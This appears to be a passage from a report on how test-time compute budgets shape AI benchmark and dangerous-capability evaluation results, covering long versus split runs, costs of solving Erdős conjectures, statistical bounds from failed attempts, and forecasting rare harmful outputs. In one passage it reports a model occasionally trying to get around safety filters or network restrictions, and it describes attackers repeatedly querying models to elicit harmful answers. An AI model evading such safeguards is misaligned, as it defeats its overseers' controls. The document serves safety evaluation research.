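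Before solving each problem, the model predicts whether it will need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or whether it should skip the problem. It first learned from examples, in which a problem was labelled as one to skip if the model had failed it in every sampled attempt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for each problem only when its answer was correct and it had predicted the right token range. After training, 87 to 92 percent of its predictions of token use matched the actual use.

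The next table shows average scores out of 3. Hard-first exams put the harder problems early, so a model that doesn't skip them may never reach the easy one.

| Model | Hard first, 1,024 tokens | Hard first, 512 tokens | Easy first, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| The same model after training | 1.12 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 | 1.19 |
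| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 1.53 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored highest of these models when the easy problem came first and 512 tokens were available. When the order was reversed, its score fell by two thirds, and the tiny trained model beat it easily.

Only part of the trained model's improvement comes from dividing the budget better. With 512 tokens, its score rose by 0.78 when hard problems came first and by 0.53 when easy problems came first, an order in which following the sequence already works well. Only the 0.25 difference comes from a smaller penalty for bad order. With a loose budget of 4,096 tokens, the trained model still led by about half a point, so the training probably also made its answers better.

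Zhao and colleagues also trained a version that didn't predict token use and was rewarded only for correct answers. In hard-first exams with 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, it scored 1.19, slightly better than the full method's 1.12. With 512 tokens, it scored 0.68 against the full method's 0.93. Rewarding the total score was enough to teach the model to manage the budget it had trained with, but predicting token use helped when the budget was smaller.

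## Spending the whole budget on one item

A mathematician who wants to settle one conjecture can spend the whole budget on it, but still has to choose between one long run and several short ones. In a long run, the model can build on its earlier work, correct its mistakes and finish tasks that take many steps. Short runs that start from scratch give it more chances to find a good idea early. They can also be done in parallel, so ten of them might finish in a tenth of the time. Some agents combine serial and parallel spending by handing parts of a long run to other copies of the model.

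### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the full budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each, reusing the runs from their budget sweep (up to ten for each model and task). The score for one run is the average success rate with the full budget. With ten runs, a task counts as solved if any of them succeeds. The table gives averages over six models at each benchmark's cap, and the total budget at which ten runs begin to do better than one.

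| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one | Tokens per run at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 | 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 | 22,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million | 0.5 to 1 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million | 0.9 to 1 million |
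| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million | 2.3 to 3 million |

On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a model writes an answer without tools, so it can make a complete attempt with relatively few tokens. On the other benchmarks, it has to write and test code, and often read files first. Splitting the budget ten ways helps on those benchmarks only once each run has at least half a million tokens, or more than 2 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

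The large gains on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam probably overstate the value of splitting. The comparison holds the total token limit fixed, but not the number of tokens used. Without feedback, 98.1 percent of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended before using their 5 million tokens because the model kept repeating an answer. If a run would stop by itself after 400,000 tokens, ten runs with a limit of 500,000 each use ten times as many tokens as one run with a limit of 5 million. Some of the 18.9-point gain may therefore come from using more tokens.

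The ten runs also mix two conditions, since five had feedback on whether each submission was correct and five did not. If a model always solved a task with feedback and never without it, a single run would succeed half the time and at least one of the ten would always succeed, even though splitting the budget had done nothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, 49.5 percent of runs with feedback succeeded, which implies about 34 percent without it. If tasks of this kind made up the whole difference between the conditions, they would account for about 8 points of the gain. They can't explain all of the gain, because McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern in a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback.

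HealthBench gives partial credit, so the researchers counted a run as successful if its best answer scored above 0.38, the median over all runs. A single run therefore succeeds about half the time. The grading model is also noisy. Compared with the consensus of two stronger models, it scored 17.0 percent of submissions more than 0.20 too high and 18.1 percent more than 0.20 too low. These errors don't cancel out when one inflated score in ten is enough for success, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do because they are symmetric. If the errors were independent, ten answers that each deserved a score 0.20 below the threshold would have an 84 percent chance of producing at least one false success. The real inflation is smaller, because the errors cluster on particular tasks and because a single run also keeps the best of its several submissions.

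The small gains on the other three benchmarks are better evidence. Ten runs had the same advantages there, with test programs as graders instead of a language model, but added only 2.8 to 6.3 points. On FrontierMath's twelve problems, 2.8 points is a third of a problem per model. However, the comparison is biased against splitting in one way. The short runs are long runs cut off early, so they don't show whether a model would have worked faster under a small limit.

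#### Newer models and long runs

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting. The reported rank correlations imply that, of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, the newer model gained less in 13 on TerminalBench, 12 on FrontierMath, 11 each on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. With only six models, a trend as strong as TerminalBench's would appear in one direction or the other about 6 percent of the time if release date made no difference.

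GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. Newer models start with higher scores, which leaves less room for improvement, but that can't explain why these models did worse. The result fits AISI's finding that newer models get more out of extra tokens. Compared with older models, they apparently gain more from longer runs and less from starting over, so an evaluator who relies on many short runs will underestimate them the most.

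### Tasks that need one long run

Some tasks can't be completed in a short run. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps, with later steps building on earlier ones. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and copy data out of a protected database. No model that AISI tested finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a total of 100 million covers at most three runs with a real chance of finishing. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would all have failed, and so would a thousand, because the pass rate at that length was zero.

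The 30 million figure applies to the models and software that AISI tested, and a more efficient model could lower it. A large budget doesn't guarantee success. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on this task with a cap of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off before reaching the cap, apparently because it lacked the ability to continue, while three other models were still progressing at the cap.

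Software projects can need even more. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI built with METR, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the model never sees. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, but a single run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that earlier models could not.

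Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000, so the model cost 0.4 to 3 percent as much. A $10 limit would have stopped the run after 4 percent of its spending.

The best rebuilt versions of gotree still failed one of 2,001 tests. Models have probably seen many of the original programs in training, since the code is public. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they had memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

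Testing a whole suite with budgets this large is expensive. MirrorCode's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. The maximum is therefore 900 billion tokens per model, about 16 times the maximum for the five main benchmarks in the sweep by McFadyen and colleagues. Even so, the seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day run less than halfway through.

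### Open problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, tests models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The checker is strict enough that false successes should be very rare, even over many attempts.

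Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Under these rules, one model can spend at most 68 × $300, or $20,400, but Astra's run exceeded that. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used the rates of a model about half as expensive. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 actually cost $545 to $572, which puts the whole run at about $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which removed one solution that had cost $405. The correction is incomplete because Astra was shown its remaining budget during the run and paced itself by the wrong figure.

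Adamczewski and Bloom report further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent configurations. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000. The further attempts don't count towards its benchmark score because they followed no fixed protocol.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
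|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These costs give a rough capability curve for a single item. On conjecture 74, one of the six attempts finished within $50, two within $100, four within $200 and all six within $300. If these shares were the true pass rates, a $300 budget would produce at least one success 67 percent of the time if split into six $50 attempts, 70 percent if split into three $100 attempts, and every time if spent on one attempt. On conjecture 126, all four attempts finished within $300, but the cheapest cost $154, so none would have succeeded with a $150 limit. The samples are tiny and the configurations varied, but the results for both conjectures favour the longer run.

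Every success on the other three conjectures cost more than $300, so the original limit would have ruled out all of them. The number of attempts mattered too, because Astra solved conjectures 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts.

Most of the money went on failed attempts. Astra made 172 complete attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five at each, and solved none. If the attempts were independent, the average pass rate on these conjectures is probably below 2 percent at the budgets used. The evidence about any particular conjecture is much weaker, since a model with a 50 percent pass rate would still fail all of three attempts with probability one in eight.

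An attempt can also fail because the formal proof is too long, even if the mathematical idea is right. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. For such a problem, the minimum budget must also cover rebuilding the missing result.

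Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which lists solutions from any source, shows that the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. At least five of the 56 conjectures that Astra had repeatedly failed on were therefore solvable. It isn't clear how much a bigger budget would have helped Astra with them, because other solvers may have had better models as well as more compute.

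### Why a suite's curve is not an item's curve

As the budget grows, the chance of solving a single item follows a differently shaped curve from a whole suite's score, even when every attempt is independent. Someone interested in one item could therefore be misled by expecting its chance of being solved to rise the way the suite's score does.

The chance that $k$ attempts at one item all fail, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially, meaning that each attempt multiplies it by the same factor. A suite's failure rate is the average of this quantity over items with different pass rates. If the pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

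$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

This is approximately a power law. Ten times as many attempts reduce the failure rate to about a tenth, whereas an exponential curve would fall much faster. The table compares the suite with three individual items.

| Attempts | Average failure, even spread | Failure, $p=0.5$ | Failure, $p=0.01$ | Failure, $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
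| 10 | 9.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | nearly 0% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | nearly 0% | 0.004% | 37% |

After 100 attempts on each item, the suite's average failure rate is about 1 percent, but an item with a pass rate of 0.001 still has a 90 percent chance of being unsolved.

The average falls more slowly than an exponential because the items still unsolved are increasingly hard. After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved items with pass rates well above $1/k$ and probably hasn't solved those with pass rates well below it. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about $1/k$ of the items have pass rates below $1/k$, so roughly that share remains unsolved.

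Other spreads give other power laws. If the share of items with a pass rate below a small number $x$ is proportional to $x^\alpha$, the average failure rate falls roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$. An even spread has $\alpha=1$. A suite with more very hard items might have $\alpha=1/2$, and halving its failure rate would take four times as many attempts. A real suite has a finite number of items, so the power law eventually stops holding. Once only the hardest solvable item and the unsolvable ones are left, the failure rate falls exponentially towards a floor set by the unsolvable items.

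If an item is drawn at random from the evenly spread suite and $k$ attempts at it have already failed, the next attempt succeeds with probability $1/(k+2)$. An even chance of solving it then requires $k+1$ more attempts, so 101 more after 100 failures. People often choose a problem because a lot of effort has already failed to solve it, which makes the suite's average an especially poor predictor of success on that problem.

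Long runs have a similar problem. An item's success rate may jump from zero to one once the budget reaches the number of tokens it needs. AISI suggests that benchmark curves rise smoothly because each larger budget makes more tasks solvable. So even when a curve is smooth, extra tokens may turn failure into success on a few items and have no effect on the rest, rather than slightly improving the odds on every item. A benchmark's curve can also be flat when the model is close to solving another item.

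### When more compute stops helping

A model that keeps submitting the same answer gains nothing from a larger budget. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, 90 percent of the gain from resubmitting came within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, three or four on SWE-Bench Pro, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Resubmitting can help more when the model learns whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On TerminalBench, models reached 90 percent of their gain within five submissions with feedback and within 14 without it. A mathematician with a proof checker can provide such feedback, but someone with an open-ended question usually can't.

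#### Attempts that fail for the same reason

Starting again helps only if the new attempt might take a different route. Fresh attempts with the same model and prompt are statistically independent, but if nearly all of them make the same mistake, the pass rate is low and a success is likely to take many attempts. Suppose a model chooses a method that never works 95 percent of the time, and a method that works half the time in the other 5 percent. Its pass rate is 2.5 percent, so ten attempts produce at least one success 22 percent of the time. Instructing the model to use the better method in five of the ten would raise that to at least 97 percent.

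The evaluator rarely knows which method is better, but can still make the attempts differ. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this when searching for security bugs in large programs. Each run focused on a different file, which made it less likely that hundreds of runs would find the same bug. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the runs began with the highest-rated files. Within one program, this is a pooled budget with the files as items.

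Some repeated attempts vary on their own. After a quick look at Astra's solutions, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of conjecture 126 also used three. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same, although one cost more than three times as much as the other.

#### Longer runs that do worse

A model can also lose a good answer during a long run. This happened often on HealthBench, but on SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct repair kept it. Without a reliable verifier, the user has to choose among the answers or accept the last one. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model could choose well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

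### Spending more than training did

How much compute a model can use productively on one task may depend on how it was trained. Many recent models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks what happens when a task gets more compute than any task did during that training. The essay is from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

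Suppose a model's longest attempts in training used 100,000 tokens. Extra tokens might improve its results only up to 100,000, or they might keep helping at a million or a billion. Tillman calls the latter compute extrapolation. He thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stopped improving at about their training limit, and that AI companies began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. This would fit AISI's finding that older models gain less from extra tokens than newer ones.

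Tillman defines the limit $N$ so that 99 percent of all training compute went to tasks that used at most $N$ each. He doesn't use the maximum because a few unusually long attempts in training shouldn't change the classification. The percentage refers to compute, not to the number of tasks. If 990 tasks used 100,000 tokens each and ten used 10 million each, the ten long tasks would be 1 percent of the tasks but about half of the compute, so $N$ would be 10 million tokens.

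But the definition doesn't always remove outliers. Tillman gives the example of a training run in which one task uses 10,000 times as much compute as each of the others. That task falls outside the 99 percent only if there are at least 990,000 other tasks. In a run with fewer tasks, it would set $N$ by itself, which is the problem the definition was meant to solve.

Tillman proposes two measures of extrapolation. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond $N$ with what the earlier trend would predict. If $f$ is a curve fitted to performance below $N$, and $y(C)$ is the actual performance at some larger amount of compute $C$, the slope is

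$$\frac{y(C)-f(N)}{f(C)-f(N)}.$$

Suppose a model scores 40 percent at $N$ and the fitted curve predicts 50 percent at ten times $N$. If it actually scores 46 percent, the slope is 0.6. A slope of 1 would mean that gains continue as the curve predicts, and a slope of 0 would mean that they have stopped.

Outside evaluators usually can't calculate either measure, because they don't know how much compute a company used on each training task. For example, they can't tell whether a run of 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode is far beyond the model's training limit.

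Independent short attempts don't require extrapolation, since each one can stay within the range that training covered. A model that stops improving at $N$ should therefore do best when a large budget is split into runs of about that length, while a model that extrapolates well can spend it on one long run. Newer models gain less from splitting, which fits this account but is weak evidence for it, because those models' training limits are also unknown.

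### The price of the successful run

The 14 successful attempts on the Erdős conjectures cost $4,566, about 2 percent of the more than $220,000 spent in total. The cheapest solutions to the five conjectures, one for each, cost $1,586 in total. Nobody knew in advance which attempts would succeed, so finding the solutions meant paying for the failures as well.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, there are on average $(1-p)/p$ failures before the first success. With an average cost of $c_s$ for a success and $c_f$ for a failure, the expected cost of a solution is

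$$c_s+\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f.$$

When $p$ is small, failed attempts account for most of the cost. At the true prices and with every attempt stopped at $300, the Erdős benchmark run would have cost about $20,300 for two solutions, or roughly $10,000 each. The two successful attempts cost $233 each on average.

Anthropic's bug searches show an even larger gap. Carlini and colleagues report running Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious bug they found was 27 years old and lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight.

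Charging the full $20,000 to this bug would overstate its cost, because the same search produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 of them and all findings counted equally, each would have cost about $500. A buyer who cared only about a bug this serious, however, would have paid the whole $20,000 for it. That figure is still only a rough estimate of what another such discovery would cost, because one success in a thousand independent runs is compatible with pass rates from about 0.003 to 0.56 percent. At $20 a run, the expected cost could be anywhere from $3,600 to $790,000.

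The $50 figure is closer to the cost of finding the same bug again once someone knows which file to examine. Even then, a run might fail.

The expected cost of a solution therefore depends on what the buyer knows before starting. Astra solved conjecture 74 in all six attempts, so the average cost of $159 is a reasonable estimate for that model. For a conjecture that Astra has never solved, there may be no finite estimate. If pass rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, half of all first attempts succeed, but the expected number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen item is infinite, because a few items have pass rates very close to zero. Setting a spending limit in advance caps the buyer's possible loss, but the buyer may stop just before an attempt that would have succeeded.

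## What safety evaluations need to measure

Developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into a network or making a weapon. An attacker will divide compute however suits the attack, so a test is most informative when evaluators divide its compute budget the same way.

### Matching the division to the attacker

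A spy agency that wants one ministry's files will spend its whole compute budget on that target. To predict the agency's chance of success, an evaluator needs the success rate on a single item when that whole budget is spent on it, using the best mix of long and short runs.

A criminal gang that needs to break into any one of a hundred firms has more choice. If the gang makes $k_i$ attempts at firm $i$ and all attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

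$$1-\prod_{i}(1-p_i)^{k_i}.$$

A gang that knows the pass rate for each firm should make every attempt at the firm with the highest rate. A gang that doesn't know the rates should start by trying each firm once. Someone with little money can afford only a few attempts or a short run, and an evaluation with a low per-item cap roughly measures what they could do.

The table compares these attackers on two made-up suites of 100 targets. In suite A, one target has a pass rate of 20 percent and the other 99 have 0.1 percent. In suite B, every target has a pass rate of 0.299 percent, so the two suites have the same average. Each attacker has 100 attempts, except the last, who has one.

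| Attacker | What to measure | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs any success and knows the easiest target | Pass@100 on the easiest item | nearly 100% | 25.9% |
| Needs any success and tries each target once | Chance that at least one item is solved | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| Wants one particular target (a hard one in suite A) | Pass@100 on that item | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| Can afford one attempt at that target | Pass@1 on that item | 0.1% | 0.3% |

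An evaluator who published only the average score would report 0.3 percent for both suites. But the gang that knows the easiest target almost always succeeds in suite A and usually fails in suite B, while the spy agency's chances are nearly three times as high in suite B. The average is a good estimate of success only for the gang that tries each firm once, and only if the suite resembles the firms it would attack. Attackers can also find the easy targets themselves, by making first attempts that use little compute or by asking the model to rank the targets, as Anthropic did with files in its bug searches.

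Some developers already define dangerous abilities by who could use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two levels of ability with chemical and biological weapons. At the first, the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. At the second, it could let a well-resourced team develop new weapons without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Neither definition includes an amount of compute, but a team that can pay for a laboratory can also pay for a lot of tokens, so a low-budget test is poorly suited to the second level.

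A low compute cap can underestimate what even an attacker with little money could do. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that fixed tests miss the capability an adversary can add by retraining a model or querying it repeatedly. Its example uses about $36 of compute, which buys eight hours on one H100 processor.

### What 500 failed attempts can rule out

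Suppose an evaluator can afford 500 attempts and the model fails all of them. If an item's pass rate is $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the pass rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The table shows what this bound would be under four divisions of the 500 attempts.

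| Division | Upper bound on an item's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 5 attempts on each of 100 items | 45% |
| 50 on each of 10 items | 5.8% |
| 101 on each of 4 items, 1 on each of the other 96 | 2.9% for the four, 95% for the rest |
| 500 on one item | 0.6%, and nothing about the other 99 |

If the attempts are spread over all 100 items and every attempt fails, the average pass rate of the suite is also at most 0.6 percent. But a single item could account for most of that average. If one item has a pass rate of 45 percent and the other 99 have a pass rate of zero, the average is 0.45 percent, yet an attacker who made ten attempts at that one item would almost certainly succeed.

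The test with all 500 attempts on one item has the same weakness at a larger scale. A pass rate of 0.6 percent is close to the worst case consistent with the data, and at that rate 1,000 further attempts would produce at least one success more than 99 percent of the time. An evaluator who initially considered every pass rate between 0 and 1 equally likely would put the chance of at least one success at 1,000 in 1,501, or about 67 percent. An evaluator who thought the task might be impossible for the model would put it lower still.

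After $n$ failures, the upper bound on the chance of a success in $m$ further attempts is $1-0.05^{m/n}$. If the attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, the bound is 95 percent, so matching the attacker's budget is not enough when the evaluator has seen only failures. To bring the bound down to 5 percent, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for each attempt the attacker will make.

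All these figures assume independent attempts under the same conditions. Suppose the evaluator ran the 500 attempts in five batches, and all the attempts in a batch followed the same plan and succeeded or failed together. The test would then provide only as much evidence as five independent attempts, and the bound would be 45 percent. The figures also apply only to the prompt, software and token limit in the test. Five hundred failures at 10 million tokens each don't limit the success rate at 100 million, as AISI's simulated network attack showed.

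### Projecting from a small test to millions of queries

When a developer releases a model to the public, many people may send it many queries, and a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict the risk from far more queries than the developer has tested.

They start from the fact that a model may refuse a query hundreds of times and then answer it. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour, so it is the attacker's pass rate on that query. From these probabilities they define three measures of risk:

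- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries and matters most if someone finds the best query and repeats it;
- the behaviour frequency, or the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold;
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once.

Aggregate risk can be high even when every query looks safe. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one almost certainly will.

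#### How the forecast works

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory describes how the highest values in large samples behave, and it gives reasons to expect that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

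where $a$ is negative. The score that only one query in $n$ exceeds is then

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

They find $a$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger $n$.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\ln p$ for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the top 1 percent of queries in a test of 1,000 have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1 percent are above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. An evaluator who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answers.

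Measuring a probability of $10^{-6}$ by sampling would take millions of answers. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence and calculating its probability directly from the model's output probabilities. This method takes a single pass through the model, but it misses other wordings of the same instructions, and an outside evaluator can use it only with access to those output probabilities.

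#### How accurate the forecasts were

For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. About 72 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method mostly works but sometimes fails badly. Their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

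A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked each answer for a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts in this experiment were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

They also used the method to allocate a compute budget. A tester looking for the most dangerous query can generate many queries with a model that uses little compute, or fewer with one that uses more. The forecasts were right about the better option in 63 percent of 223 cases. Always choosing the option that was more often better would have been right in 54 percent. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

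None of these tests went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions, but they didn't test that. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that random noise in the highest scores usually makes such forecasts too high, but a rare kind of query that is missing from the test makes them too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

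Replaying real conversations has a similar limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how a developer can have a new model regenerate the replies in past conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it would help, unless the failure depends on a new ability that the past conversations didn't require.

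Very low rates can still matter. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions during internal use. A rate just below 0.01 percent would mean almost 100 cases per million completions.

The extreme-value method forecasts the effect of more queries, not of longer runs. If a task can only be done in a long run, the method can't forecast success on it from short attempts, however many there are.

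### The case for testing at the attacker's budget

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He wants developers to publish performance as a function of compute and to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. According to his slides for a 2026 guest lecture at Stanford, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, while current agent software can keep a model working for days or weeks. A one-hour test would have covered everything o1 could do with a question, but it covers only a small part of what such an agent could do.

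Tommaso Cerruti (2026) argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model may look safe in a limited test but not be safe against an attacker who generates many versions of a prompt, uses other models to improve them, and moves compute to whatever seems to be working. Because a large payoff can justify a large budget, he says evaluators should assess risk at several levels of effort.

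This economic argument also shows how much evidence an evaluator would need. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and a success is worth $V$ to the attacker. Attempts pay off on average when $pV>c$, so the evaluator has to show that $p$ is below $c/V$. With the bound of $3/n$, that takes about $3V/c$ failed attempts, at a total cost of

$$\frac{3V}{c}\times c=3V.$$

Ruling out a profitable attack on a $1 million target would take about $3 million worth of failed attempts, regardless of the cost per attempt, if the evaluator pays the same prices as the attacker and has no other evidence. Few evaluators could afford this for one target, let alone a suite, so most have to extrapolate from cheaper tests. The calculation leaves out attackers who aren't after money and will spend whatever they have.

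AISI is trying to work out how large a compute budget must be before a model's failure is good evidence that it can't do the task. It plans to define these "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute. With a smaller budget, a model may score low only because its runs ended too early.

However, the check could miss rare successes. In the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, a task counts as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two runs. Suppose a larger budget raises the pass rate on a dangerous task from zero to 10 percent. Five runs would include at least two successes only 8 percent of the time, so the model's reach would usually look unchanged, but an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time. Requiring two successes is sensible for comparing models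 because it screens out lucky runs. In a danger test, though, a single success at the higher budget should be enough to show that the lower budget was too small.

### Objections to high-budget testing

The most practical objection is that evaluators lack the time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far less time with models before release than they used to, while compute costs are rising. More money can't always make up for lost time, because a single run may take weeks; one run on MirrorCode took 19 days.

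Evaluators can limit costs by using very large compute budgets on only a few tasks, as AISI does with its hardest ones. But they can't choose those tasks from short runs alone, because a model that fails a task in a short run might solve it in a longer one or might never solve it.

#### Feedback that an attacker wouldn't have

High-budget tests often give the model feedback on whether each submission is correct, which can make it look more dangerous than it is. McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback most realistic where a real check exists, such as running code, and least realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. Someone writing a software exploit can run it to see whether it works, but someone given 100 different recipes for a toxin, of which one is right, may be unable to identify it without long and risky laboratory work. Pass@100 counts this as a success, even though the person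 has a 1 percent chance of picking the right recipe first.

Attacks on live systems have the opposite problem, because feedback is available but a failed attempt may alert the defenders. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads to detection with probability $d$, which ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before detection is

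$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 5 percent chance of being detected, and detection ends the attack, the attacker has about a 17 percent chance of ever succeeding, however much they can spend. Pass@k would approach 100 percent as the number of attempts grows. The 17 percent limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target's software.

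#### Forecasts that may be wrong

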